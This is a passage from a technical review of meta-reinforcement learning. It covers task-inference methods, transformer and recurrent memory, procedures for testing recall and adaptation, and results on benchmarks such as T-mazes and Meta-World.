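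Researchers continue to build on MAML's gradient-based adaptation, as in *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Beck and colleagues describe a variant, CAVIA, that adapts a short vector fed into the policy and leaves the other weights unchanged. This can reduce overfitting when the tasks differ in only a few respects.

### PEARL and VariBAD: estimating the task

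Task-inference methods try to turn the problem back into multi-task training. One part of the agent, a network, learns to estimate which task the agent faces, and the policy takes that estimate as an input. The estimate is a probability distribution over a short vector, z, that represents the task.

In PEARL, by Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, the agent begins a trial by drawing a value of z from a starting distribution. It acts for a whole episode as though that guess were correct, adds the experience to its record, updates the distribution and draws again. This is a learned form of posterior sampling. The update treats each transition c_n, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, as a separate piece of evidence:

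q(z | c₁, …, c_N) ∝ Ψ(z | c₁) × Ψ(z | c₂) × … × Ψ(z | c_N)

where the network computes each factor Ψ. PEARL's main advantage is that it can learn from old data. The policy trains on everything in storage, while the estimator trains on recent data, which is closer to what the agent will collect on a new task. Rakelly and colleagues report that PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less training data than earlier methods on six simulated control problems.

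The product does not depend on the order of the transitions. This works when the agent can see the full state, which is the case PEARL addresses, but it fails in the corridor game. Suppose the agent sees red, turns left and earns 1, then in the next episode sees green, turns left and earns nothing. Red must then mean left. If the two rewards were swapped, red would have to mean right. Both histories contain the same transitions in different orders, so the estimator gives the same result for both. To learn the rule, an agent has to connect each reward with the colour that came before it, and PEARL discards that connection.

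VariBAD, by Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, uses a recurrent network for the estimate and updates it at every step. The policy receives the whole distribution, usually as a mean and a variance, so it can act differently when it is unsure. To train the estimator, a second network tries to predict all the states and rewards of the trial, past and future, from the current estimate. At each step t, training maximises

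𝔼_{z∼q_t}[log p(τ | z)] − KL(q_t ‖ q_{t−1})

where τ is the full record of the trial and q_t is the estimate after t steps. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalises the estimate for moving further from its previous value than the new evidence justifies. After training, the agent no longer needs the prediction network.

Zintgraf and colleagues compared exploration strategies on a small grid with a hidden goal. Each trial had six episodes of 15 steps. A Bayes-optimal agent searched the possible squares systematically and, from the second episode on, matched an agent that knew the goal. VariBAD matched that agent from the third episode on, while posterior sampling needed all six. This is good evidence that the policy benefits from receiving the uncertainty as an input, although the exact belief is easiest to approximate on a grid this small.

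The extra training signal makes these methods more stable than RL² in many cases, but they fail when the learned variable cannot represent a new task. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that PEARL's single bell-shaped distribution blurs together distinct kinds of task. It also describes a circular problem early in training, when the estimator needs informative data that only a competent policy can collect. To address these problems, Meng and colleagues train the estimator on a simplified robot, then freeze it and reuse it on more complicated ones. Their method needed 38 million interaction steps for four robot bodies, compared with 160 million for a competing method.

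### Transformers that read several episodes

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) calls recurrent networks the default way to carry memory across resets, but *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) describes a shift towards transformers. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) explains that transformers can be trained with the same scheme as RL², using the context in place of the hidden state.

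A recurrent network has to compress the whole trial into one state, which is the case for using a transformer instead. In *Efficient Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Shala, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) argue that such summaries tend to favour recent steps, mostly from the current episode. A transformer can attend to the first episode as directly as the last, if both fit in its context.

The steps an agent needs do not always fit in a transformer's input. TrMRL, an early transformer version of RL² that Hoppmann and Scholz describe, refines its estimate of the task from layer to layer, but Shala and colleagues note that it reads only the five most recent transitions. In the corridor game, those five would no longer include the light by the time the agent reached the junction. AMAGO, the transformer agent by Grigsby and colleagues from the previous section, reads long sequences that span several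 episodes. This lets it use much earlier steps but takes more computation, because attention compares every step with every other. Ten episodes of 200 steps require 2,000² = 4 million comparisons, and *METTA* (2026) treats this growth as a central obstacle to long trials.

ECET, designed by Shala and colleagues, reduces computation by working on two levels. One transformer turns a stretch of L steps from each episode into a single vector, and a second combines the vectors from n episodes into a description of the task. Shala and colleagues put the number of comparisons at n² + L² instead of n²L². For ten episodes of 200 steps, that is 40,100 instead of 4,000,000. But the formula counts the first transformer's work for only one episode. Encoding all ten afresh would take nL² + n², or 400,100 comparisons, which is still about a tenth of n²L².

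This saving assumes that a sample from each past episode is enough and that the order of the episodes doesn't matter. ECET could miss the light or the reward if the sample is short. Its second transformer also receives no information about the order of the episodes, which is harmless while the task stays fixed but would hurt performance if the rule changed during a trial.

Transformers are also hard to train by reinforcement learning. Beck and colleagues report that large ones have needed a curriculum, in which tasks get harder by stages, and distillation from another trained network. Some recent work avoids this difficulty by training on recorded data. One such method, algorithm distillation, trains a network to imitate the learning histories of other agents, including their improvement over time. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) applies it with Mamba,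 a type of network whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of its input. Such papers often use the term "in-context reinforcement learning" for adaptation that happens in the context, with no change to the weights.

Agents trained on recorded data can still struggle with unfamiliar tasks. According to *Vintix II* (2026), a 2025 model that used algorithm distillation across many domains did well on its training tasks but had limited success on new ones. *Vintix II* replaces algorithm distillation with a decision-pretrained transformer, which learns to predict good actions from a sample of experience. The paper reports substantially better results on unseen tasks, across domains from robot control to heating systems.

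### RL³: adding ordinary value estimates

Ordinary reinforcement learning is slow, but it keeps improving and works on any task. *RL³* (Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2023) tries to give RL² these strengths by running an ordinary algorithm inside each trial. As the agent acts, this algorithm estimates Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Besides its usual inputs, the main network receives the estimates for the current state and counts of how often the agent has tried each action there. The estimates and counts start from scratch in every trial.

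The estimates address RL²'s weaknesses in long trials and on unfamiliar tasks. In a long trial, they compress any amount of experience into a few numbers and approach the true values as data accumulates. The network can rely on its learned shortcuts at first and increasingly on the estimates later. On an unfamiliar task, the shortcuts may mislead the agent, but the estimates remain valid because the algorithm that computes them assumes nothing about the task distribution.

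Bhatia and colleagues found that RL³ earned more reward than RL² over long trials, did better on tasks outside the training distribution and needed much less meta-training. The comparison was fair because their version of RL² already used a transformer and followed Ni and colleagues' implementation advice. Their experiments covered only problems with discrete states and actions, where value estimates are comparatively easy to compute, so the evidence for RL³ is weaker in continuous control.

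The value estimates also depend on a good description of the state. At the junction of the corridor game, a left turn is correct half the time under either rule, because red and green are equally common. If the state includes only the junction, the algorithm would value both turns at 0.5 and learn nothing about the rule. If the state also includes the colour, the estimates distinguish the two rules after a single episode, but another part of the agent must remember the colour.

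## Testing recall within one episode

The corridor game tests only recall if the designer fixes the rule, so that red always means left. An agent that remembers the colour then turns correctly every time, while one that has forgotten it guesses correctly half the time. A high score may come from a memory mechanism or from a context long enough to include the light.

### Where an agent keeps what it has seen

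A transformer reads a window of its last K steps, where K is the context length. It can read an old step inside the window as easily as a new one, but it loses any step that leaves the window. Longer windows also take more storage. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a transformer that kept its whole history needed about 6 KB more for every step, or 24.58 MB after 4,000 steps, while a recurrent network needed 3.1 KB throughout.

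A recurrent network reads only the newest step, so its K is 1 and everything older has to survive in its hidden state.

A third option is an external store, which the network writes to and reads from. Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *ELMUR*, built a transformer of this kind. ELMUR divides an episode into short segments, and each of its layers has a fixed number of memory slots. The network reads the slots while it chooses actions and updates one slot per layer at the end of each segment. It fills empty slots first. When none are left, it takes the slot that has gone longest without an update and blends in new content:

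m ← λm_new + (1 − λ)m

After k such updates, the original content has a weight of (1 − λ)ᵏ, so with λ = 0.1 the weight halves in about seven updates. A cue can last longer because the network computes the new content partly from the old, so it can copy the cue forward.

In their paper on classifying memory tasks, Cherepanov and colleagues separate K from the longer stretch of the past that such a mechanism makes usable, which they call the effective context:

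K_eff = μ(K) ≥ K

Here μ stands for the memory mechanism. An agent with only a window has K_eff = K. For a recurrent network or an external store, K_eff has no fixed limit in principle, so it must be measured experimentally.

A transformer can sometimes use information from further back than its nominal window. For example, if a three-layer transformer saves its results from earlier steps and each layer reads those from the last 40 steps, including the current one, information can travel 39 steps per layer, or 117 steps in all. A tester who wants K to be a strict limit therefore has to cut the input itself to the last K steps.

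### The correlation horizon

Suppose an event begins at step t_e and lasts for Δt steps, and the agent needs to know about it at step t_r. Cherepanov and colleagues define the correlation horizon as

ξ = t_r − t_e − Δt + 1

ξ is the number of steps from the end of the event to the decision. In the corridor game, the light is visible only at step 0 and the agent turns at step 10, so ξ = 10.

They call recall short-term if the event is still inside the agent's K steps when it decides, and long-term if it is not. The labels therefore depend on the agent as well as the task. A delay of 50 steps tests short-term memory in a transformer with a window of 100 steps and long-term memory in a recurrent network. Their test procedure has four steps:

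1. List each event together with the later decision that depends on it. If there are no such pairs, the task cannot test memory.
2. Calculate ξ for every pair, and note the shortest and the longest.
3. To test long-term memory, set K below the shortest horizon, so that every event has left the window by the time the agent needs it. To test short-term memory, set K above the longest.
4. Run the experiment and interpret the score according to the setting.

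If K lies between the two extremes, some decisions depend on the window and others on the memory mechanism, so a single score mixes the two.

In a T-maze with a corridor of 20 steps between the starting cell and the junction, the agent sees the cue at step 0, walks the corridor during steps 1 to 20 and turns at step 21. The cue and the turn are the only pair, so ξ = 21 − 0 − 1 + 1 = 21. If the cue stayed visible for the first three steps, ξ would be 19.

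A tester could use K = 10 for the long-term test and K = 25 for the short-term one. Both are far enough from 21 that it doesn't matter whether K includes the current step. An agent that always succeeds at K = 25 but is right only half the time at K = 10 has no working memory beyond its window. If it succeeds at both, its memory mechanism must be retaining the cue. If it fails at both, it could not use the cue even when the cue was within its window, so its failure at K = 10 doesn't show that it forgot. With a recurrent network, K is always 1, so the tester has to vary the length of the corridor instead.

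### Mixed lengths can hide a failure

Cherepanov and colleagues used Minigrid-Memory, a small grid world, to show what can go wrong without this procedure. The agent starts near an object, such as a key or a ball, then goes down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at the end. They used a map of size L = 21 and gave a transformer agent a window of either 22 steps, long enough to include the first object, or 14 steps, too short to include it when the corridor was at its full length.

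The agent with the 14-step window appeared to have long-term memory when the corridor's length varied from episode to episode, but it failed when the corridor was always full length. Some of the varied corridors were short enough for the first object to stay in the window, and success in those episodes raised the average. For instance, if half the corridors fit in the window, an agent with no other memory would always be right in those episodes and right half the time in the others. Its average score would be 0.75, which could be mistaken for imperfect long-term memory.

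The choice of score can also mislead. By default, choosing the correct object in Minigrid-Memory earns

1 − 0.9t/T_max

where t is the number of steps taken and T_max is the limit. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) criticises this formula for mixing success with speed. On the map used there, T_max is 845. An agent with perfect recall that takes 500 steps would earn 0.47, while an agent that guesses after 20 steps would average 0.49. The fraction of correct choices is a better measure of recall. The size of the agent's view matters too. Narrowing it from 7 × 7 squares to 3 × 3 forces the agent to look for the first object, which adds a test of exploration.

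### Training length and test length

Cherepanov and colleagues trained and tested two agents in the T-maze at different corridor lengths. Both learned by imitating recorded behaviour. One was a Decision Transformer, which chooses actions from a fixed window of recent steps. It has no other memory, so it can only guess once the cue has left the window. The other was an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what its hidden state keeps and discards. An LSTM can in principle carry a cue down a corridor of any length, but this one's performance collapsed when the training corridors were 600 or 900 steps long.

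That failure probably came from training. Storing one bit takes no more of the hidden state after 900 steps than after 9, but for the network to learn to keep it, an error at the junction has to propagate back through hundreds of updates. A recurrent agent's effective context therefore depends on its training as well as its design, so a tester should report the training length along with the test length.

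ELMUR avoided the problem by training on short corridors, with a window of ten steps and three segments. It then made the correct turn every time in corridors of up to a million steps, 100,000 times its window. Cherepanov and colleagues also trained a version on each of seven length ranges and tested each version at eleven lengths from 9 to 9,600 steps. Every version succeeded at every length.

Success in a T-maze with a long corridor reveals little about how much an agent can remember, because the agent needs to keep only one bit, whatever the corridor's length. On simulated robot tasks in which the agent must remember a colour, ELMUR succeeded in 89% of attempts with three colours to choose from, but in 19% with five and 23% with nine. With five colours, a robot that picked at random and handled the objects perfectly would succeed 20% of the time. These tasks also require the robot to see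 and move accurately, so forgetting may not be the only cause of the failures.

The small number of runs also limits these results. The classification paper used three training runs per experiment, and the ELMUR paper used four for the T-maze. T-maze agents often either learn the task completely or end up guessing, so one failed run out of three can lower the average from 1 to 0.83.

### Recall and credit assignment

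An agent can also fail a memory test because of poor credit assignment, meaning that it never learned during training which of its actions led to the reward. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to measure credit assignment separately from memory. The memory length of a policy is the number of recent steps that its choice of action depends on. The credit assignment length of a decision is the smallest n for which the best action earns more than any alternative over the next n steps. The credit assignment length of a whole task is the largest such n among the decisions the best policy makes.

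The Passive T-Maze and the Active T-Maze differ almost only in credit assignment. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent starts at the cue and has to remember it for the whole episode of T steps. It receives a penalty of 1/(T − 1) for each step on which it is behind schedule, so it learns immediately that it should keep moving, and the credit assignment length is 1. In the Active T-Maze, the cue is one cell to the left of the start. The agent must first step away from the junction to read it, and that step is rewarded only at the final turn, so the credit assignment length is T.

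With ten runs per setting, transformer agents solved the Passive T-Maze at every length up to 1,500 steps, while LSTM agents began to fail at 250. Both failed the Active T-Maze at 250 steps. The transformers reached the junction, and their Passive results had shown that they could remember a cue for that long, so Ni and colleagues conclude that the transformers failed at credit assignment. A tester who used only the Active version would have mistaken this for a memory failure.

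By the definitions of Cherepanov and colleagues, however, the 1,500-step result measures short-term memory, because the transformer's context covered the full episode. The same maze tested the LSTM's long-term memory, because its context length was one step (K = 1). The comparison can help someone choose between the two agents, but it does not show that a transformer can remember anything outside its context window.

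In the Passive Visual Match task, an agent can earn a high total reward without remembering what it saw. The agent sees a colour, collects apples and then has to go to the square with the matching colour. In the longer versions, transformers earned much more reward than LSTMs because they collected many more apples. But the transformers chose the right colour only about a third of the time, which is close to the rate for an agent without memory.

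### Tasks that need little memory

Ni and colleagues estimated by hand how much memory and credit assignment a range of existing tasks require. In this selection, T is the episode length.

| Task | Longest episode used | Memory the best policy needs | Credit assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-Maze | 1,500 | T | 1 |
| Active T-Maze | 500 | T | T |
| Autoencode (POPGym) | 311 | T | 1 |
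| Repeat First (POPGym) | 831 | 2 | 1 |
| Minigrid-Memory, 17 × 17 | 1,445 | At most 51 | At most 51 |
| Key-to-Door | 530 | Short | T |
| Simulated robots with hidden speeds or positions | 1,000 | 2 or a few steps | Short |

A long episode does not always require long memory. In Minigrid-Memory, a competent agent reaches the objects within 51 steps, although the limit is 1,445. Repeat First rewards the agent for repeatedly reporting the first value it saw, for up to 831 steps, but an agent that answered correctly one step ago can copy its last answer. The same loophole can undermine the K and ξ procedure, because setting K below ξ does not guarantee that an agent needs internal memory if it can leave itself a reminder in its actions or in the environment.

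Atari games, one of the most common benchmarks in reinforcement learning, are poor tests of recall for a similar reason. A single frame of a ball game does not show which way the ball is moving, so designers usually stack the last four frames into one observation. This gives the agent almost everything it needs at each step and leaves few delays over which to test recall. Rewards also tend to come soon after the actions that earn them, so Ni and colleagues find that these games require little memory or credit assignment.

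Hiding some of a simulated robot's readings places little demand on memory, because an agent can work out its speed from two successive positions. Transformers needed more training data than LSTMs on most of these tasks, so a tester using these tasks to choose a memory design might reject transformers despite their better recall over long spans. Tao and colleagues add that researchers have tested most methods for partial observability only on hidden readings of this kind or on added noise, which leaves out problems such as objects passing behind one another or an opponent's unknown intentions.

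### Many delays in one task

POPGym contains 48 tasks, and an average over all of them may not show where an agent's advantage comes from. Cherepanov and colleagues divided them into 33 puzzles, most of which rely on memory, and 15 reactive tasks. ELMUR's total score was 10.4 and the Decision Transformer's was 5.8. On the reactive tasks alone, the Decision Transformer was slightly ahead, 9.3 to 9.2, so ELMUR's lead came entirely from the puzzles.

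Some POPGym tasks combine short and long horizons. In the version of CountRecall that Wang and colleagues used, the environment deals 104 cards from four categories, and at every step the agent must report how many cards of one category have appeared so far. The answer may depend on a card from the previous step and another from a hundred steps ago. No K is below the shortest horizon, so the basic procedure cannot isolate long-term memory here.

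Wang and colleagues dealt with this by separately scoring the questions whose evidence had already left the agent's buffer of recent steps. The agent reads up to 32 recent steps exactly and keeps a short summary of everything before them, which it rewrites after each block of 32. It answered 98.6% of the separately scored questions correctly, compared with 99.8% for a transformer with the full history and 93.7% for a recurrent network. An agent trained to work without a summary still got 53.8% right by guessing and using recent cards.

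They also interfered with the summary in trained agents to test whether decisions depended on it. In a T-maze with a corridor of 128 cells, all the agents with memory had succeeded every time. Resetting the summary after each block lowered their agent's score to that of an agent that always turns the same way. In CountRecall, they replaced the summary with one from a different game, and the agent's answers followed the other game's counts until the next rewrite. Leaving the summary in place but blocking the agent from reading it also lowered the score. These interventions are better evidence of memory than a high score alone, because they change what the agent has stored without changing the task.

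However, removing a memory from a trained agent can exaggerate how much the task depends on it. In CountRecall, an agent whose summary was reset scored well below the 68% overall accuracy of an agent trained without the summary. The agent trained without it had learned to make the most of recent cards, which the other agent had never needed to do. To measure how much memory adds, a tester should therefore also train an agent without it.

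Robot experiments support the same approach. *μVLA* (2026) describes a test that freezes a robot's memory early in the episode. The robot kept part of its success on tasks where the cue appears in the first frames, but failed at intercepting a moving object, which requires continually updated memory. On cue-recall tasks, memory helped most when the robot chose one action at a time. When it chose a longer series of actions at once, it used its memory less often, so the test underestimated what memory could contribute.

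### Replacing outdated cues

In an ordinary T-maze, the agent can store the cue and never change it, but in many real tasks old information becomes wrong, as when someone moves an item in a warehouse. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can replace outdated information with the Endless T-Maze, which joins several corridors in one episode. Each corridor starts with a new cue that cancels the last one, and an episode counts as a success only if every turn is correct.

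The experiment compared an LSTM, a transformer called GTrXL, and two structured memories, FFM and SHM. FFM lets old information fade at set rates, while SHM learns which parts of its memory to strengthen or weaken. The corridors were either all ten steps long or of random length up to ten steps.

| Corridors | Length | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
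| 3 | Fixed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| 10 | Fixed | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| 3 | Random | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 10 | Random | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The LSTM performed best, especially when corridor lengths were random. Shchendrigin and colleagues credit its forget gate, which learns when to discard old content. They tested this by comparing three recurrent networks. The one with no gates succeeded in only a few settings, the one with two gates did better, and the LSTM, which has three, adapted best to corridors of new lengths. This is fairly good evidence that learned forgetting helps recurrent networks.

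The comparison between families is weaker. GTrXL did no better than chance even with a single corridor, where it had no memory to replace and the whole episode fit in its context. Its low scores on longer mazes therefore don't show how well transformers update their memory. The researchers suggest that GTrXL trains poorly when rewards are rare. This would also explain why transformers mastered 1,500-step corridors in the experiments by Ni and colleagues, where feedback came at every step.

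Outdated memory alone does not explain FFM's zeros. An agent that always followed the first cue would still get all three turns right a quarter of the time. FFM did worse, so it may have failed to turn at the right moment or to finish the maze.

Shchendrigin and colleagues describe the published error margins as standard errors over ten runs, but several are too large for that. The standard error of ten scores between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.17. With five fixed corridors of ten steps, for example, the LSTM scored 0.69 ± 0.31, which three runs scoring 1, 1 and 0.07 would give. The larger differences in the table would probably hold even with fewer runs, but the smaller ones may not.

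In Color-Cubes, a harder game in the same paper, the agent must find cubes that sometimes jump to new positions. With three cubes, every agent scored zero, so the result cannot rank the agents or show whether the difficulty lies in updating the map, keeping several facts apart, or learning the game at all.

### Recall with new objects and longer delays

*Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory* (Faulkner, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to test whether recall generalises. Its 13 tasks include spotting the difference between two rooms and finding the way back to a goal. Each task had a small and a large version for training and two held-out versions, one of medium size and one larger than anything in training. A larger version could have a longer delay, more objects or a bigger arena. Both held-out versions also changed the stimuli, for instance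 by using new colours.

The best agent combined an LSTM with an external store, which it cleared at the end of every episode, and an extra training signal for predicting what it would see next. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is human performance, it averaged 92.9 in training, 56.2 on the medium held-out versions and 52.6 on the extra-large ones. An LSTM alone scored 73.0, 40.2 and 35.6. These averages come from three runs per task.

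Most of the best agent's 40.3-point drop (36.7 points) already appeared on the medium versions, whose size was within its training range. Longer delays therefore cannot be the main reason for the drop. The change of stimuli is a more likely reason, although the design does not test it separately.

The average also combines very different results. In one task the agent had to learn which way to look for each picture, and it scored 74.3 out of 75 with new pictures and a longer list. In another it had to remember a handwritten digit and where that digit later appeared. Training used the digits 0 to 4, and the held-out versions used 5 to 9. The plain LSTM did best here, but its score fell from 37.2 out of 50 in training to 25.1 on the medium version and 17.5 on the longest, so both the new digits and the longer delay may have hurt it. Testing old digits at long delays and new digits at familiar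 delays would show how much each matters.

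## Testing adaptation to tasks the agent has not seen

The corridor game has only two tasks, so a test of learning on unseen tasks needs a larger distribution of tasks. The designer keeps some of them out of training and uses them only for testing. The agent also needs several episodes on each test task, because a single score does not separate what it already knew from what it learned during the trial.

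### The test procedure

1. Freeze θ, the lasting parameters set by the outer loop. The inner loop still runs, so an RL² agent updates its hidden state and a MAML agent takes gradient steps from its frozen starting point.
2. Draw the held-out tasks and check that none of them appeared in training.
3. Run a full trial of H episodes on each task. Clear the agent's memory before the first episode but not between episodes, and run every episode even if the agent succeeds early.
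4. Average the scores over tasks for each episode number and plot the averages. This is the adaptation curve.
5. Run the reference agents on the same tasks and add their curves.

Shala and colleagues tested ECET, their two-level transformer, by filling its memory with zeros at the start of each task and then letting only the memory change. They ran 50 episodes on each of ten variations of every held-out skill, with five separately trained agents.

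The first test should use the same H and E as training. If the first E episodes do not count, the plot should mark them, since low scores there may result from deliberate exploration. A longer trial can then show whether the agent keeps learning past the trial length used in training.

### Reference agents

A curve is hard to judge without knowing what scores were possible. Four reference agents provide scores for comparison, and the corridor game illustrates how the agents differ. All four are assumed to remember the colour of the light.

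| Reference agent | Scores in episodes 1, 2 and 3 | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Told the task | 1, 1, 1 | The score with nothing left to discover |
| Best possible learner that starts ignorant | 0.5, 1, 1 | The unavoidable cost of discovery |
| Trained on single episodes | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | What a general policy achieves without using earlier episodes |
| Trained from scratch | About 0.5 each | How much new experience meta-training saves |

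The score of an agent that already knows the task can serve as an upper limit, but that limit can be unrealistic. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides each score in ColorGrid, a navigation game, by that of an imaginary agent that jumps straight to the best square. A real agent has to travel there, so it will normally score below 1 even if it knows the way.

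The Bayes-optimal agent, the best possible learner that starts without knowing the task, is a fairer target when testers can compute it. It can also expose mistakes in the test. For example, if an agent averaged well above 0.5 in the first episode of the corridor game, some input must have revealed the rule.

This learner is hard to approximate well. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) describes GLiBRL, an agent that applies Bayes' rule exactly to a simplified task model, which is linear in features learned by a network. The policy receives only the average of the resulting belief, because including the uncertainty made training unstable. Exact updating therefore does not make GLiBRL a Bayes-optimal explorer.

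The agent trained on single episodes needs the same training tasks as the agent under test and a similar amount of training. Otherwise a difference between them could come from better general skills. The agent trained from scratch needs far more than H episodes. Beck and colleagues estimate that standard reinforcement learning may take hundreds of thousands of steps to find one goal on a circle, which a meta-trained agent can find in a handful of episodes. The useful figure is how much experience the agent trained from scratch needs to match the meta-trained agent's final score.

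### Reading the adaptation curve

A high score in the first episode shows a good general policy. The agent has no earlier episodes to draw on, so its success comes from its weights and anything it learns during that episode. You and Kurniawati call their test "zero-shot" because the agent starts with no data from the task, but it updates its estimate of the task at every step, so its score can include the effect of fast learning.

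A rising slope shows cross-episode adaptation. In the corridor game, the rise from 0.5 to 1 comes from carrying the rule past a reset.

If an agent's learning curve still rises on kinds of task absent from training, the learning procedure itself transfers. The agent might instead have learned a shortcut that works only on tasks like those in training, such as checking the few places where goals usually appear. Its curve would then rise on those tasks but stay flat on others.

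A flat curve can mean that the agent learned nothing or that it had nothing left to learn after the first episode. The second was true of ECET, whose return on new variations of a block-pushing task was high in the first episode and stayed high through all 50. Shala and colleagues conclude that ECET does not depend on how much experience it has of the current task. But the curve gives no evidence of cross-episode adaptation, even though ECET's memory covers 25 episodes. The goal's position was hidden, so the agent presumably found it during the first episode, which could last 500 steps. Shorter episodes or rarer rewards would leave more to learn in later episodes.

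### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) is the best-known large test of this kind. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes how the company trained it on generated 3D games with hidden rules. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube take their place. The agent sees the world in first person and often has to experiment to find out which objects to combine. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The paper calls an attempt a "trial" and a series of attempts an "episode", the reverse of the usage in *RL²*.

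The main agent, AdA, trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks, with up to six episodes per trial. DeepMind then tested it on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, with up to 13 episodes per trial. To approximate unlimited practice, DeepMind trained a copy of the agent further on the test tasks and measured AdA's scores relative to that copy's. AdA improved with more episodes on over 80% of the tasks, and the largest gain came in the second episode. Its first-episode score matched that of an agent trained only on single episodes, so learning to adapt had not made it worse at first attempts.

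DeepMind's curve shows the score in the last episode of trials of different lengths, while the curve described above shows the score in every episode of one long trial. AdA receives information about the attempt and the time as inputs, so it may behave differently in the third episode of three than in the third of 13. The two kinds of curve therefore should not be plotted on the same graph.

DeepMind compared AdA with human players on 30 hand-designed, held-out tasks. Both median scores rose with practice, and AdA's rose at least as steeply as the players' in most tasks, especially over the first few episodes. The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so DeepMind also plotted each side's scores relative to its own best. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that AdA learned at a human pace than that it played better than people.

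AdA's 1,000 test tasks were new combinations of familiar elements. AdA failed a hand-designed task that people could solve, in which the player must use one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in the training games. The objects also start in the same places in every episode, so an agent can improve partly by repeating a successful route. Moving the objects between episodes would show how much of the improvement depends on knowing the rules.

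### New goals and new skills

The Meta-World benchmark separates small changes in the task from large ones. It contains 50 skills for a simulated robot arm at a table, such as opening a door or sweeping a block into a hole, and all of them use the same format for observations and actions. Meta-World calls each skill a task, but each is a family of tasks because the positions of objects and goals vary.

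ML1 trains and tests on one skill and changes only these positions. ML10 trains on ten skills and tests on five others, and ML45 trains on 45 and tests on five others. A high ML1 score shows that an agent can find a new goal for a skill it already has, while ML10 and ML45 test whether it can learn a new skill. Testing on a robot with a different body would go further. Meng and colleagues reuse task knowledge across bodies, but they train a separate movement controller for each one, so their experiment doesn't test a fully frozen agent.

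The same benchmark name can refer to different tests. *METTA* follows a common convention that hides the goal's position in ML1 but reveals it in ML10 and ML45. In its version of those two benchmarks, the positions may also change between episodes, so remembering an earlier goal would not help. The skill and the way the objects behave stay constant. Grigsby and colleagues hide the goal in ML45 too, so their agent has to discover both the skill and the goal.

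Grigsby and colleagues note that Meta-World's reward functions have also changed several times. One revision put them on a more consistent scale, because an agent could otherwise recognise a skill partly from the size of its rewards. *Meta-World+* (2025), a standardised version of the benchmark, preserves earlier task definitions so that researchers can reproduce past results. Researchers should still report the reward version and whether the goal is visible when they publish a score.

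### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent agents succeed in fewer than half of their attempts at held-out skills when their weights stay frozen. ECET's success rate on held-out skills was about 35% on ML10 and 40% on ML45, compared with more than 80% and 60% on the training skills. The two held-out results do not show that training on 45 skills works better than training on ten, because the benchmarks hold out different skills.

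GLiBRL had the highest average success on both benchmarks in You and Kurniawati's comparison of eight methods. They used ten training runs and reported the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results so a few unusual runs matter less. They took the scores for several of the other methods, including ECET, from Shala and colleagues' paper.

A variant of the older method MAML did much worse in *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025), with 21.0% on training skills and 13.2% on held-out ones. The highest ML10 figure here, 56.8%, comes from *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026). But that method learns by imitation and updates its weights by training briefly on each new skill, so it belongs in a different comparison.

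| Work | Held-out success, ML10 | Held-out success, ML45 | Training and runs | What changes during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shala and colleagues | About 35% | About 40% | 50 million steps, 5 runs | Memory |
| You and Kurniawati | Highest of eight methods | Highest of eight methods | 20 million steps (ML10) and 50 million (ML45), 10 runs | Estimate of the task |
| *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* | 13.2% | Not tested | 300 outer-loop iterations | Weights, by MAML's inner loop |
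| *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* | 56.8% | 37.5% | Imitation learning | Weights, by fine-tuning |

With five held-out skills, a single skill can change the average by up to 20 points. MAML's 13.2% is the average of 42% on closing a door, 20% on sweeping a block into a hole, 4% on opening a drawer, and 0% on both pulling a lever and placing an object on a shelf. Closing a door accounts for nearly two-thirds of that average, and opening a door was one of the training skills. MAML's result therefore looks more like transfer to a closely related skill than a general ability to learn skills.

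Rankings can also hide failure. In You and Kurniawati's ML45 results, GLiBRL tied with five other methods for the second-best average rank on picking an object from a bin, behind ECET. Shala and colleagues had found that those five almost never succeeded at this task, so the tie probably means that GLiBRL failed too. Success rates for each skill should accompany any average or ranking.

### Adapting to new rewards

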